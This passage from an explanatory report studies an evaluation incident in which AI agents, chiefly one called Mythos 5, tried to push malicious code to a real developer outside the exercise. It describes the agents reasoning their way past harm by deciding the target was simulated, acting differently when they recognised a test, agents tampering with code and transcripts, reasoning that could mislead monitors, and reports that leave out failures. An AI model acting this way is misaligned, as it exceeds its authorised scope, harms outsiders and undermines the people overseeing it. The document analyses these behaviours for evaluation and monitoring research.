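### Reasons that prove nothing

Mythos 5 gave many reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated, and most were poor. In 90 percent of its answers to that question, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated. Plenty of human programmers keep such a file. By Bayes' rule, a clue that is about equally likely whether the developer is human or simulated should leave the odds nearly unchanged.

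Seventeen percent of answers also contained a circular argument. It held that the developer couldn't be an outsider because a real exercise would never authorize an attack on one, which assumes that the exercise had authorized this attack. Twelve percent cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an invented world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason for concluding that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them per answer than any other model they compared. They call this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that depends partly on which conclusion would let the agent finish its task acceptably. They suspect that training favored such reasoning because it led to completed tasks, much as training on people's approval can favor wrong answers that sound right.

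The fact that all the bad reasons pointed the same way is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that was just poor at this kind of inference might produce the same list. The developer was a real person, so a model arguing for that had plenty of good evidence to use, and bad arguments would mostly be for the false conclusion. Poor inference doesn't as easily explain why less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid reasons, or why Mythos 5 gave more of them as its attack went on.

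A better test would reverse the incentive. The target would be part of the exercise, but the agent could finish sooner by treating it as a real target outside the exercise and leaving it alone. A model prone to motivated reasoning should then make bad arguments that the target is real.

The headline *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) is only partly right. Among the replays that ended in an attack, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. The headline fits the runs in which harm never came up, but in the others the model considered it and attacked anyway.

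Reasoning that explains harm away can also mislead a monitor. In separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor, a program that checks transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed one of these incidents because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

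### A hundred other scenarios

Replaying one attack many times still tests only one situation. UK AISI explained in 2025 that it is easier to test what a model can do than to find out whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which began with a permitted target and notes on failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it held back, read its reasoning to see why.

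| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
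| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero on the 100 scenarios, but they mostly gave different reasons. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack where the obstacles are smaller, and Opus 5.5 would not. The replays of the July incident support this. They began after the agent had overcome the early obstacles, and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack while Opus 5.5 never did. A supervisor who saw only the scores would have rated the two models equally safe.

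The comparison also casts doubt on earlier tests. Before release, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5's behavior and found it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, but here the rates were 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 8 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on how much text it could process and ended early, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. More likely, the earlier tests included too few situations like these, in which a hard task has stalled and an outsider offers a way forward.

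### Evaluation awareness

The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much better at noticing that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2 percent of runs, though when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it named an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over whether training or awareness made the newer models behave better. AISI's own position is more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment, because awareness rose as attacks fell.

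People also behave differently when they work out what a test is for, as some of the students in Even and colleagues' disguised test did. A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter for AI agents. If a model recognizes a share *w* of its tests,

observed rate = *w* × rate when it recognizes the test + (1 − *w*) × rate when it doesn't

If a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and never attacks in those, an observed attack rate of 1 percent means that it attacks in 10 percent of the situations it takes for real. Normally, 300 runs without an attack would show that the true rate is probably below 1 percent. But if the model recognized 270 of those runs as tests, only 30 are informative, and the rate in real use could still be as high as 10 percent.

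Awareness of being in a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were made up. It might behave better on the real internet, so its attack rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models, but GPT-5.6 Sol called its results made up in only 24 percent of runs.

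Even so, dismissing an attack because the model said it was in a simulation would be a mistake, since models also say this during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that this happens in 0.76 percent of real tasks inside the company, or about one in 130. If a model treats a suspected simulation as permission to attack, some of those tasks are at risk. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

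More realistic tests would help, but agents can be good at working out where they are. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent the institute ran in a closed environment in 2026. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

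### Why a clean report is weak evidence

Most people who delegate a task to an agent never read its transcript. They read its final report, which can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true. For example, an agent may describe everything it completed and leave out that a missing file kept it from doing the rest.

To see what such omissions do to a reader, suppose that an agent completes 90 percent of its tasks and always files a clean report when it does. If it also files a clean report after half of its failures, then the chance that a task with a clean report was completed is

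0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95

The reader was already 90 percent confident before reading the report, so the report has added very little. If the agent hid only one failure in 20, a clean report would raise the reader's confidence to over 99 percent. These rates are invented. How much a clean report should raise confidence therefore depends on the agent's record of admitting failure, which a reader can't learn from the report itself.

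An omission can mislead the person relying on a report even if the model didn't plan to deceive them. The model may not mention the missing file because the instructions asked for a short answer, or because, during training, people preferred reports that sounded finished.

AISI's hacking exercise required the agent to submit the flag with no explanation. If the attack on the developer had worked and led to the flag, the agent's final answer would have been correct but would not have shown how it got the flag.

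An agent can sometimes tamper with the other records too. In simulations described by Anthropic, agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. A supervisor needs some records that the agent can't write to, such as a log kept by a separate system, or else has to check the work directly in the files.

### Who noticed

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the July attacks came to light after the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation. The investigation that followed uncovered the agents' unsanctioned actions. The team spotted the first sign of trouble without watching the agents or judging their intent.

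The developer also stopped the malicious code. One refusal doesn't show how often people in that position would notice a problem. But a reviewer has an advantage over someone trying to diagnose an agent, because a doubt about the code is enough reason to refuse it. The developer didn't have to decide whether the submitter was a person or whether the mistake was innocent.

Reviewers who have to reach a verdict do much worse. In the programming test by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted almost half of the wrong programs that a model wrote after RLHF, even though the programs were short and the evaluators knew that some would be faulty. An agent's transcript, by contrast, may run to hundreds of steps, most of them harmless, and its supervisor usually has other work to do.

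The amount of material is also a problem. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI later scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, with almost 4 million messages, for similar behavior. At ten seconds a message, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them. So programs have to do most of the searching, and people review what the programs flag.

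That arrangement can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because bad runs are rare. If a monitor caught 8 of the 10 bad runs among AISI's 122 and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, it would raise 8 correct alarms and about 11 false ones. Reviewers who get used to false alarms may start to dismiss alarms, which in believability-test terms is a response bias toward "harmless".

AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, find the parts worth investigating and check their interpretation against the transcript. The last function may matter most. Denisova and Cairns found that players who expected a game to adapt saw adaptation in ordinary play, and a reviewer who expects a rogue agent could likewise mistake a clumsy file search for scheming. Researchers could measure how much such a tool helps by planting known faults in a set of transcripts,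 giving half the reviewers the tool, and counting the faults each group misses and the harmless actions it flags. AISI is also adding live monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests, which could stop an action before anyone knows why the agent attempted it.

### Behavior or the model's internals

Developers' main evidence is still how a model behaves across many different situations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, by hugobowne, summarizes how Anthropic gathers this evidence. One model, the investigator, puts the tested model through 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 written scenarios, and a separate model scores the tested model's behavior on roughly 30 measures. The investigator can invent the results of the tested model's actions, or rewind a conversation and try something else. This lets it test reactions deliberately, as BotPrize judges did when they tried a trick on an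 opponent to see how it responded.

The case for this approach is that a developer mostly needs to predict what a model will do. If a model behaves well in a thousand varied scenarios, including some designed to tempt it, that rules out many goals it might have had. The July incident also supports the approach, because the replays, which are behavioral tests, showed that the agent would attack regardless of who the developer was. Neither its transcript nor its answers had established that.

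In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi counters that looking highly aligned and being highly aligned are "related but very distinct things". Writing about the earlier Mythos Preview, thezvi called it essentially inevitable that such a model would appear aligned, since it had both the incentive and the ability. On this view, good test results become weaker evidence of alignment as models improve. The argument goes too far if it means that every test is useless, because Mythos 5 also had the ability to appear aligned and still failed AISI's test in 60 percent of runs. But it applies well to a model that passes a test while recognizing it as one. Such a model may be aligned, or it may be behaving well because it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind won't show which.

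Evidence from inside the model might help show what an agent intended. Researchers can record a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a text and producing the next word, and look for patterns associated with particular ideas. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne gives an example from early versions of Mythos Preview. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced the description "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability." Anthropic was "fairly confident" that such episodes were attempts to finish users' tasks by unwanted means and didn't reflect a hidden goal. It hadn't seen the same behavior in the final version.

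If the tool's description was accurate, it is better evidence of intent than the actions alone, since an honest mistake could have produced the same actions. But the description is generated text, and its references to strategy and deniability may overinterpret the numbers, as Heider and Simmel's students overinterpreted the movements of triangles. The description also covers only a moment, so it could show a plan to cheat on one task without showing why the model cheats or how often.

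Tools that read internal activity can also fail on models unlike the ones they were developed on. The detector that Wen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on a model that had not been trained to deliberately write bad programs.

The July attack would make a good test of these tools. Researchers could find the internal patterns that appear when Mythos 5 reads about plainly real people and plainly fictional ones, then check which appeared as it submitted the code. If the patterns for real people appeared while the written reasoning described a simulated character, the innocent reading would be hard to defend. If the patterns for fictional people appeared even with all 16 corrections in place, the model would seem to have been mistaken in a way that evidence couldn't correct. That kind of mistake might be just as dangerous to the next developer.
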